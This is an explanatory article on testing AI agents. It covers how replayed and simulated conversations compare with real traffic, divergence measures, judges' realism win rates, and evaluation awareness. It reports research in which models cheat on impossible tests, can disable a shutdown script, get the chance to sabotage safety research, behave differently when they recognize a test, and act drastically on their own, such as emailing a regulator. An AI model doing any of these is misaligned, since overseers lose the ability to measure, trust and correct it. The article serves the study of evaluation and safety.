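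The forecasts were worst for six faults that mostly matter in agent work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll describe the errors for these faults as about 37 times larger than for the others. That factor is hard to interpret because they also report an average error of only 3.6-fold for a group of eight faults that includes these six. The errors for the six faults were also significantly larger on a second measure, which allows for chance in rare events. WildChat contains little that resembles agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

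Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of these models also appear in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Very different test populations can therefore produce nearly the same ranking, perhaps because both methods mostly measure a model's general tendency to make ordinary mistakes. The agreement is on an overall score and doesn't show that either method can forecast how often a particular fault occurs.

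### Later forecasts

OpenAI has kept using the method for new releases. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to replay GPT-5.5's conversations. The company forecast that sexual content would become about 40% more common and harmful replies about mental health about 40% less common, with no other significant changes. Each test had up to a 10% chance of a false alarm, and OpenAI didn't correct for running several tests, so one of the two changes could well be noise.

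To check the environment, OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 regenerate replies in its own conversations. The median error was 1.2-fold. Chance alone produces errors of this size and larger for rare faults. If a fault appears k₁ times in production and k₂ times in the simulation, the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates has a standard error of about

√(1/k₁ + 1/k₂)

With ten cases each in simulation and production, the standard error of the log ratio between the two rates is 0.45, so even a perfect simulation would be wrong by more than 2.1-fold about one time in ten. OpenAI found that most of the remaining errors were consistent with this sampling noise, which suggests that the environment has improved a lot since the study of GPT-5.4.

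However, OpenAI could not fairly check its full forecasts for GPT-5.5 against production rates, because it changed the simulation too much after that release. In April it had estimated that 56 in 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies would violate its harassment policy. In July it estimated 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no significant difference between the two models on harassment. Most of the sixfold gap therefore probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measured the rate. To learn how accurate its forecasts are, a company has to keep a copy of the old simulation and graders until it has checked the forecasts against production.

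### One reply and no reaction

Each replay ends after one new reply, because the real user's next message answered the old agent's reply. Suppose a customer told a shop's old agent that a kettle was broken, the agent asked for the order number, and the customer supplied it. If the new agent asks for a photograph instead, the log doesn't show whether the customer would have sent one, argued or left. The shop's engineers can check whether asking for a photograph follows the returns policy, but not whether the customer would have got a refund.

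Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That is reassuring for faults that a grader can spot in one reply, such as harassment, but less so for an agent's success rate, which depends on the whole conversation. An engineer who wants to continue past the first reply needs a simulated user, and simulated users tend to be too cooperative.

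The replay also can't include the new kinds of request that users bring once they have learned what the new model can do.

Privacy rules limit which conversations a company can replay, and people who refuse to share their data may ask for different things from those who agree. OpenAI automatically removes identifying information from conversations before replaying them, which can affect the results. When the simulation predicted more fabricated facts from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4, OpenAI suspected that this removal was causing false positives and might be affecting the two models differently.

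A company launching its first agent has no agent conversations to replay. It may have records of customers talking to its human staff, which show what customers ask for, although people may write differently to a machine. It could also release the agent to a small share of customers and use their conversations to test the next version. To test the first version, it has to build a set of scenarios and find another way to check how closely they resemble the traffic it expects.

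## Comparing a set of scenarios with real traffic

A company that has written its own scenarios can check them as soon as it has some real conversations, for example from a limited release. It compares the whole set of scenarios with the whole set of conversations, rather than judging whether a single transcript looks real.

### Class shares and total variation distance

The simplest comparison sorts both sets into the same classes. If class k has share pₖ in production and qₖ in the suite, the total variation distance is

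TV = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

The total variation distance between the test suite and production traffic is 0 when each class has the same share in both, and 1 when they have no class in common. It is also the share of the suite that engineers would have to replace to match the production mix.

For the shop's four classes, the distance is ½(0.30 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.30. If the agent's success rate within each class is the same in the test and in production, the change in mix can move its overall rate by at most 30 points. A change that large would require an agent that always handles order-status questions correctly and always fails on billing disputes and messages with several requests. Agent A's success rates differ less between classes, and its overall rate fell by 14.4 points.

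Chance makes the distance look larger than it is. If the suite matched production exactly, a random sample of 100 real conversations would still be about 0.07 away from it on average, and a sample of 1,000 about 0.02. With 20 equally common classes instead of four, the figure for 100 conversations rises to about 0.17. Broad classes can make the distance look smaller than it is by hiding differences such as a lack of late returns.

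### Precision and recall

A suite has low precision if it contains many cases that real users rarely or never produce. It has low recall if it leaves out cases that real users often produce. Total variation distance combines the two faults in one number, while the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can emphasize either, depending on its direction:

- forward: KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)
- backward: KL(Q‖P) = Σₖ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ)

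P stands for the production shares and Q for the suite's. The forward divergence is large when a class is common in production but rare in the suite, which means the suite has low recall. If a tenth of customers ask about gift receipts and no scenario covers them, the forward divergence is infinite. The backward divergence is large when the suite is full of cases that rarely occur in production. For the shop's suite, the forward divergence is 0.30 and the backward divergence is 0.28.

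The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each set with M, the average of the two:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It runs from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69, and is 0.07 for the shop's suite. Engineers can also measure precision and recall without sorting cases into classes. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) compares synthetic conversations with real ones, measuring precision as the share of synthetic conversations that fall close to the bulk of the real ones, and recall as how much of the range of real conversations the synthetic ones span.

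Low recall is usually a more serious problem than low precision, because reweighting can give surplus scenarios less weight but can't add missing ones. Low precision may also be deliberate, as in a test suite of rare attacks.

In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) put seven faults into a τ²-bench agent to show what a narrow suite can miss. If a fault affects b of a suite's N scenarios, it can lower the pass rate by at most b/N. For four of the five faults that Yadav could trace to particular scenarios, this limit was no higher than the 10-point drop that counted as a detection. A suite containing only straightforward requests detected none of the faults. A more varied suite of the same size detected one of them in 5 of 20 random draws.

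### Simulated and real users in 500 clusters

Classes such as "billing dispute" describe what customers want. Their behavior is harder to classify, because nobody has a complete list of the ways people talk to an agent. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) derives its classes of behavior from the conversations themselves.

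They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. For each one, a language model summarized what the user was trying to achieve. Each of 24 simulated users then pursued the same goals in new conversations with an assistant built on Qwen3.5. The comparison had three steps:

1. A language model described the user's behaviour in every conversation under six headings: requests, responses to the assistant, background information, communication style, and two standard schemes for labelling what each message does. Its instructions told it to leave out the topic.
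2. An embedding model turned each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers. A clustering program then sorted the real and simulated conversations together into 500 groups.
3. The researchers calculated each group's share of the real and of the simulated conversations, and from these the divergences.

They also compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users for some of the simulators, computed from either the behaviour descriptions or the raw conversation text.

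| Who plays the user | Coding, behaviour | Coding, raw text | Writing, behaviour | Writing, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | – | 0.020 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.059 | 0.466 | 0.319 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.054 | 0.479 | 0.282 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.170 | 0.411 | 0.361 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.042 | 0.613 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.149 | 0.660 | 0.414 |

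Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users on coding. Every simulator was further from real users on writing than on coding. UserLM-8b, a model trained to play users, came closest on writing, but its training data came from WildChat and overlapped with the test.

Two random samples of n conversations from the same traffic, sorted into k groups, have an average divergence of roughly (k − 1)/(4n), which is 0.025 here. Chance therefore explains nearly all of the difference between the two sets of real users, but only about a tenth of Gemini's divergence of 0.246.

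A Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.246 implies a total variation distance between 0.35 and 0.67, so at least 35% of Gemini's coding conversations would have to move to other groups to match the real ones. For writing conversations, the minimum is 67%.

The forward and backward KL figures need more caution. On writing, Qwen3.5-2B's Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.660 implies a KL divergence of at least 1.8 in each direction, but the published values are 0.630 and 0.642. The likely cause is smoothing, which adds a small amount to every share to prevent division by zero. If the researchers added 1/500 to each group's share, they pulled both distributions halfway towards an even spread. The figures can still help rank simulators, but they understate how much real behaviour the simulators miss.

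To check the groups, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 graduate students 25 sets of three behaviour descriptions, two from one group and one from another. The students picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The descriptions within a group are therefore similar. The students didn't see the conversations, so this check can't show whether the descriptions were accurate. The ranking of simulators barely changed when the researchers changed the clustering method or varied the number of groups from 50 to 2,000.

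### Why raw text hides the gap

In the raw text of coding conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 looks almost like a real user, and closer to one than Gemini does. In behaviour, it is much further from real users than Gemini is. Mehri and colleagues attribute the low figures for raw text to shared words and meaning. A real and a simulated user who both want a program to sort a spreadsheet will write about spreadsheets. Similarly, an engineer who embeds the shop's test messages and real messages and finds them close together may have learned only that both sets are about parcels and refunds. The effect is weaker for writing conversations, where even the raw text shows a clear gap between real and simulated users.

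The separate headings show where the behaviour differs. For coding, Gemini's divergence was 0.126 on how users make requests and 0.550 on communication style. It missed behaviours such as terse, businesslike messages and added others such as greetings and thanks.

One of the schemes for labelling messages, which uses a list of 12 labels such as "inform" and "thank", is less informative because even two sets of real users had a divergence of 0.321 on it for coding. It also provides only weak evidence for Mehri and colleagues' conclusion that simulators miss some of the variety in real behaviour. They point out that the forward divergence on these labels tends to exceed the backward one, but the same is true between the two sets of real users (0.630 forward and 0.414 backward).

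### Mixing simulators

Randomly choosing Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 to simulate the user in each conversation gave a divergence of 0.226 on coding, lower than with either model alone. Mixing helps when two simulators err in different directions. However, mixing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Gemma 4 31B raised the divergence from 0.297 for Gemma alone to 0.346.

Many simulators err in the same direction. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, far less than the divergence between any of these simulators and real users. If a shop tests its agent with three customer simulators and gets the same success rate each time, the agreement may only reflect errors the three share. Zhou and colleagues concluded from their experiments on τ-bench that agreement across simulators can't replace a check with people.

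### Goals, behaviour and the assistant

Every simulated user in this study received a goal taken from a real conversation, so the study measures how simulators behave once they have a goal. A perfect score would not show that a suite contains the right mix of goals. To check the mix, the shop needs to separately compare the goals in its scenarios with those in its log.

The assistants also differed. The real users had talked to ChatGPT, mostly years earlier, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5. People ask fewer follow-up questions when the first answer is good, so some of the gap may come from Qwen3.5 being the better assistant. Mehri and colleagues did not measure whether a smaller gap makes the results of an evaluation more accurate.

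Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) used fixed categories instead of clusters in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, which makes the results easier to act on. They compared simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones from 16 domains, such as travel planning and job applications. With GPT-5.2 playing "a human user", the total variation distance between simulated and real users was 14.7 points out of 100 for what they asked for and 27.5 for the feedback they gave. Giving the model a persona suited to each task, such as someone newly diagnosed with diabetes, barely changed either figure but raised the distance for what users revealed about themselves from 58.0 to 91.5. These simulated users wrote an average of 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users. A shop that adds detailed personas to make its suite more varied could end up with simulated customers who talk mostly about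 themselves.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test asks whether two sets could be random samples from the same population. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a version that uses a trained classifier. For the shop, it would work like this:

1. Take equal numbers of test conversations and real ones, and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
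3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the conversations set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce.

If the two sources are the same, the classifier's accuracy on n conversations averages 50%, with a standard error of 1/(2√n). With 100 conversations set aside, an accuracy above about 58% is significant at the 5% level. The shop can then read the conversations that the classifier labelled most confidently to see how the tests differ from real traffic.

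Maximum mean discrepancy needs no classifier. It uses a similarity score for pairs of conversations and calculates

MMD² = (average similarity within the tests) + (average similarity within production) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

With averages of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, the result is 0.20. If the sets come from the same population, the result should be close to zero. To see how large a value chance could produce, the engineers shuffle the labels many times and recalculate the result each time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note two drawbacks. Someone has to choose the measure of similarity in advance, and the result has no natural unit, which makes it harder to interpret than a classifier's accuracy.

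A non-significant result doesn't show that a suite is representative, because the test may be too weak to find the difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried several tests on research papers from different fields. For one pair of fields, a fast version of maximum mean discrepancy detected the difference in 24% of trials, while a neural-network classifier detected it every time.

Small samples can also hide a difference. If only the mix of classes differs, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. For the shop's original suite that is 65%, and a test on 100 conversations would detect the difference about 92% of the time. If the suite instead matched production except that 5% of traffic had moved from order status to messages with several requests, the best possible accuracy would be 52.5%, and the same test would detect the shift only about 13% of the time. The shop would need to set aside about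 2,500 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A significant difference between simulated and real behaviour may also have little effect on the success rate. In the study by Mehri and colleagues, a simple classifier separated the two with an accuracy of 91% to 99.6%, depending on the simulator and the task. Even 91% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.82, and a distance of 0.82 would allow the success rate to differ by anything from zero to 82 points.

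### Distance and evaluation error

Total variation distance is a poor guide to error. If 30% of the shop's traffic moves from order status to returns, the distance is 0.30 and agent A's success rate falls by 2.4 points. If the same share moves from order status to messages with several requests, the distance is the same but the rate falls by 17.4 points. A shift of only 5% to messages with several requests lowers the rate by 2.9 points, more than the 30% shift to returns does.

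A difference in style can produce an even larger distance without causing any error. Suppose every test message starts with a greeting and no real message does. A classifier could separate the two sets perfectly, but if the agent handles both kinds of message equally well, its success rate will be the same on both.

For other kinds of model, too, the distance between two sets of data can be a poor guide to how accuracy will change. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, tested an image classifier on photographs with different kinds of damage. Two of the damaged sets were almost equally far from the training photographs, with maximum mean discrepancies of 87.63 and 88.35, but the classifier's accuracy was 66.5% on one and 47.7% on the other. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy rose after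 a large shift in census data on income.

*Control+Shift* (2024), however, found that image classifiers lost accuracy roughly in proportion to the distance between the new images and the training images. The researchers generated these shifts themselves, and the rate of loss differed between models. A company could perhaps use distance as a rough forecast if its traffic kept changing in the same way and it had already measured the effect on the same agent, which would require graded production results.

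With simulated users, a test can be worse even when the distance is smaller. A different group, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, replayed real sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as web apps and games. They deliberately degraded the simulated users in ten ways and checked which measures detected the changes. One measure was the overlap between the actions of simulated and real users, which equals 1 − TV.

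Ending conversations too early made the simulated users look more like real ones, because the unaltered versions talked for too long. When the researchers had up to half of the simulated users approve broken work, none of the measures that compared whole populations distinguished the altered set from the original. Users who approve broken work can make a poor agent look good, because they end the conversation before the agent has to fix anything. Among the six simulators that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared, the one that behaved most like real users did not rank agents most accurately.

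A set of scenarios can also match real traffic in how often users do something, but not in what prompts them to do it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* looked at what people wrote after an assistant had challenged or endorsed something they said. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while one GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Showing the simulator examples of real replies lowered its rate to about 24%, closer to that of real users, but it still reacted almost equally to challenges and endorsements. It would have seemed to improve if only overall pushback rates had been compared. Two Claude simulators reacted to challenges much as people do but pushed back far too often overall.

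### Predicting held-out production cases

To test whether a suite predicts production success rates, engineers first have to finalize the scenarios, the weights and the rule for success, and write down the success rate they expect in each class. Then they use the same rule to grade a random sample of later production conversations that nobody has used to build or adjust the suite, and compare the results with the rates they expected.

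The comparison needs a large sample. Agent A's reweighted forecast of 72.6% has a standard error of 3.0 points. If the shop grades 400 production conversations, the observed rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so any result between about 65% and 80% would be consistent with the forecast. Grading more conversations helps only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the test suite. If the suite had 400 tests in production proportions and the shop graded 1,000 conversations, the margin would shrink from about 7 points either way to less than 5.

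The engineers should also compare the classes separately, since errors in different classes can cancel out. A sample of 400 would contain about 120 billing disputes, just about enough to detect a 15-point gap between test disputes and real ones.

If the shop can't grade that many, *Failing Loudly* (2018) suggests starting with the cases that a classifier most confidently identifies as coming from the new population. If the agent handles those correctly, the shift is probably harmless. If it fails on many of them, the shop has found a problem, but it can't use the failure rate as an estimate for all customers, because it picked the most unusual conversations.

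Any such check requires true outcomes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a method that raises an alarm only when a model's performance has become significantly worse. It too needs correct answers from deployment, although they may arrive late. The shop might have to wait a few weeks to see whether a customer who accepted a refund writes in again.

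A forecast should also be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as last month's production rate. If the suite's forecasts aren't more accurate over several releases, the shop has no reason to trust the suite's overall score. A correct forecast for agent A also doesn't show that the suite can compare A with B. To test that, the shop would have to randomly assign half of its customers to each agent and see whether the suite had picked the better one.

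## Testing whether simulated runs can be told apart from real ones

Comparing whole sets of conversations can reveal that a suite has the wrong mix. To check whether a single simulated run looks real, researchers use a discriminator test. A language model judge is given two transcripts, one real and one simulated, and tries to pick the real one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the simulated one. This rate is 0% if the judge always identifies the simulation and 50% if it can only guess.

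A suite can have a high win rate and still be unrepresentative. If the shop built a suite entirely from genuine conversations about returns, a judge comparing them with other production conversations could only guess, but agent A would score 90% on the suite and 72.6% in production. A two-sample classifier would detect the mismatch, reaching up to 85% accuracy, because it could learn that every test is about returns. The judge in a discriminator test sees one pair at a time, without labelled examples, so it can't learn what the suite leaves out.

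### Real materials and suspicious tasks

Most of this research concerns safety audits. In an audit with Anthropic's tool Petri, an auditor model plays the user and invents the system prompt, the tools and their results, while the model under test tries to do the task.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. They tested this on five scenarios about reward hacking, where a model cheats to meet the measure of success instead of doing the task. In each scenario, the user asks for a bug fix and forbids changing the software's tests, but one of those tests is impossible to pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the tested model and the judge. Across 50 audits per condition, the average win rate rose from 4.6% with standard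 Petri to 32.8% with the library.

The judge's reasoning described runs as "too clean" much less often but mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor has more to keep track of in a real codebase. All the real runs came from Kissane's own use of Claude Code, mostly for lower-stakes tasks, which may have given the judge an easy clue.

Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. This is only weak evidence that realism makes no difference. If the cheating rate were around 30%, the rates in two sets of 50 audits would have to differ by about 18 percentage points to be significantly different. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, also with a wide margin of error.

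Real materials help less when the task itself is suspicious. In another of the team's scenarios, the tested model learns that a newer version is about to replace it and can disable the shutdown script. The win rate stayed near 0% even with the library. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) call this kind of suspicion task-driven. They distinguish it from environment-driven suspicion, which comes from fake-looking tools or users. At the UK government's AI Security Institute, they built a close imitation of Claude Code for Petri. When they used it to recreate ordinary tasks from staff coding sessions, even the best judge identified the simulated run only 62% of the time. Judges still recognized the simulation when the scenario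 gave a model the chance to sabotage safety research.

A test isn't necessarily invalid because its task makes the model suspicious. Souly and colleagues argue that if real users bring the same tasks, the model will be about as suspicious in production. Kissane and colleagues found some support for this when they compared real transcripts with one another. Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick real conversations containing harmful requests as the fake ones.

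Better wording has a limited effect too. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B many real WildChat messages and had it write new ones in the same style. The auditor then used Llama in five scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The opening message's win rate rose from 23% to 47%, but the full transcripts' win rate didn't improve.

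The judge's reasoning suggests why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%, but it still often cited the harmful subject and the tidy story. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, it also tended to cite a harmful subject but rarely a tidy story, so fixing the story would probably help more. A shop could waste effort in the same way by adding real customers' typing errors to a test suite in which every complaint escalates in three neat steps.

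Newer models are often better at recognizing simulated runs. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had each tested model judge its own audits. They also tried a method called critique refinement. A copy of the tested model criticizes each action the auditor plans, the auditor revises the action, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use.

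| Tested model and judge | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The method also made the audits drift from their purpose, especially with GPT-5.5, whose criticism rarely took that purpose into account. To remove the effect of suspicious tasks, the researchers had Petri recreate 50 real Claude Code tasks. No single method reached a 20% win rate with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so the simulated environment itself still looks fake to these models.

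### Simulated tools for coding agents

When Williams and colleagues replayed coding tasks, they had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools by writing the results of tool calls. They used about 120,000 runs of the coding agent Codex by OpenAI's own staff, sampled uniformly from those for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 redid the final turn. The tool simulator had four resources:

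- the original run, so that an identical call could get the identical result and a similar call a plausible one
- a copy of the codebase from the time of the run, in which the simulator could execute commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

A judge built on GPT-5.4 saw the shared beginning of each task and the two versions of the final turn in random order. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Each resource the researchers tested helped on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up.

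The simulator's access to the original run may explain much of this success. When GPT-5.5 issues the same command as GPT-5.4 did, the simulator can return the real result from the log. The log is less useful when the new model acts differently, which is probably when new faults are most likely.

Williams and colleagues also tuned the simulator against this judge, alternately improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's over eight rounds. A judge not used in the tuning might spot more of the simulated runs.

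A realistic tool result can also be wrong. If the simulator reports a successful upload that the real service would have rejected, the judge may notice nothing odd, but the agent will get credit for a task it would have failed.

### What a win rate of 50% means

Judges tend to pick the second transcript as the real one. In a check with ten simulated audits and ten WildChat conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 picked the simulated run as real 7 to 9 percentage points more often when it was shown second than when it was shown first. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the difference was 30 to 43 points.

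One remedy is to show the judge every pair in both orders and average the results. This gives real and simulated runs the same advantage from position, but the simulation's average win rate can still be too high. A judge that always picked the second transcript would give even a crude simulation a win rate of 50%. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript regardless of content in 8% of pairs and is right about the rest. Simulated runs would win 8% of the time in second place and never in first, for an average of 4%. Opus 4.5's actual averages were 4.4% and 7%, so position could account for most of its mistakes. Evaluators should therefore report the rate for each order as well as the average.

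The same two judges were better at telling simulated runs from real ones when they rated one transcript at a time. Every simulated run had a lower average rating than every real one, a win rate of 0%. When Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts in pairs, the win rate averaged over both orders was 28% to 45%. Single ratings may be closer to the situation of a model under test, which sees only its own conversation. But they also produce false alarms. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 confidently rated some real coding sessions as tests. Using several measures is safer than relying on either of these alone.

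These problems affect an individual win rate more than a comparison between two methods scored by the same judge. The rise from 4.6% to 32.8% probably reflects a real improvement, because single ratings also improved and the tested model was less likely to mention being tested. But the 32.8% may not apply to other judges. In a pilot with 50 comparisons, audits made with the same kind of library never fooled Opus 4.5, even in the second position.

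Real runs don't necessarily win half of their comparisons, because some real sessions look odder than others. Lim and Neo (2026) measured this baseline in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them. A judge then compared the original sessions, the continuations, and audits that the auditor built from scratch with 30 other real sessions. The ten originals won 43% of the time, the 90 continuations won 42%, and the audits built from scratch won 29%. The continuations were therefore about as realistic as the sessions they came from, even though they won less than half of their comparisons.

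However, each continued transcript begins with real text, which may account for much of its score. Differences between the original sessions explained 92% of the variation in the continuations' win rates, while the choice of tested model or scenario explained almost none.

As with success rates, an average near 50% can hide opposite errors in different classes. The shop's simulated customers might always seem more real than people when they ask about an order, but always be recognizable as simulated in a billing dispute.

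### Tests that the model can recognize

If a test suite has too few late returns, its score is wrong whether or not the agent notices the shortage. Evaluation awareness, by contrast, involves a difference between test and production that the tested model can detect and respond to.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable tests are by giving transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs in each group of traditional tests as evaluations. Other monitors searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee its work. The table shows selected results.

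| Source of the runs | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
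| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real traffic it wrongly flagged came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

With more than 200,000 conversations in each group, the difference between 5.38% and 5.12% is too large to be chance, but it is far smaller than the gap between either figure and the one for traditional tests. This comparison was also an easy case for simulated deployment, because GPT-5.2 was replying in its own past conversations.

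Suppose an agent mishandles 10% of the requests it classifies as real and 1% of those it flags as likely tests, and that it flags requests as often as OpenAI's detector does. Its failure rate would be about 1% on a traditional suite and about 9.5% in both production and simulated deployment.

Models mention being tested much less often than they can identify a test when asked. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the first rate as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and the second as probably close to an upper bound. For OpenAI's scheming tests, these bounds would be 27% and 100%. Nearly all of the 27% comes from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 44% of runs. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than the company's earlier models did.

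### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Even if a detector labels every run as a test, the agent might have acted the same way in real use. OpenAI's detector answered a direct question about a finished transcript, while an agent handling a refund may never consider whether the customer is real. An agent can also recognize a test and do what it would have done anyway, as when a model recognizes a competition problem but still has to solve it.

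To show that awareness of being tested changes behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes while keeping the task the same. The simplest way is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a note to each prompt stating that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour, which greatly reduced the bias it measured. A belief about testing can therefore change behaviour, although few evaluations inform the model this explicitly.

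The wording of a note about whether a scenario is an evaluation can affect how a model behaves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to produce a particular marker under evaluation. The model produced the marker more often when the prompt said the scenario was an evaluation, and almost never when the prompt said it was not. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

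Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning to add or remove the suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites two experiments with conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had little effect on how open-weight models behaved on benchmarks. In an earlier experiment, reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions. Both results could be right, because the experiments measured different behaviour.

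Experiments that alter a model's internal activity are harder to interpret. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose activity changed when a model's reasoning mentioned a test. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level nearly eliminated such remarks. The model QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, which might suggest it had been refusing because it suspected a test.

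But refusals also fell in runs where QwQ-32B hadn't mentioned a test, and such mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. The same neurons also promote refusal directly. When Feng and colleagues preserved that part of the neurons' output, about half of the lost refusals returned. An experiment that suppresses awareness in this way can therefore change behaviour for reasons unrelated to awareness.

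Comparing a realistic test with an unrealistic one has a similar weakness, because making a test more realistic often changes the task. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes that roughly halved how often Claude models mentioned being tested. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity to act, which was less prominent in the revised scenarios.

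Critique refinement also had mixed effects, making concerning behaviour more common in three of the four models but less common in GPT-5.5. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5 had mostly misbehaved by taking drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing when it couldn't reach anyone in charge. That situation never arose in the realistic audits.

The shop could run a cleaner experiment on its own agent by taking real requests and adding an obvious sign of a test, such as a customer named Test User, to half of them, with everything else unchanged. Its engineers would need about 1,250 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in agent A's success rate, or fewer if they ran every request both ways. The published experiments on awareness mostly measure refusals, bias and misbehaviour, so they can't show whether a customer-service agent completes more refunds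 when it recognizes a test.
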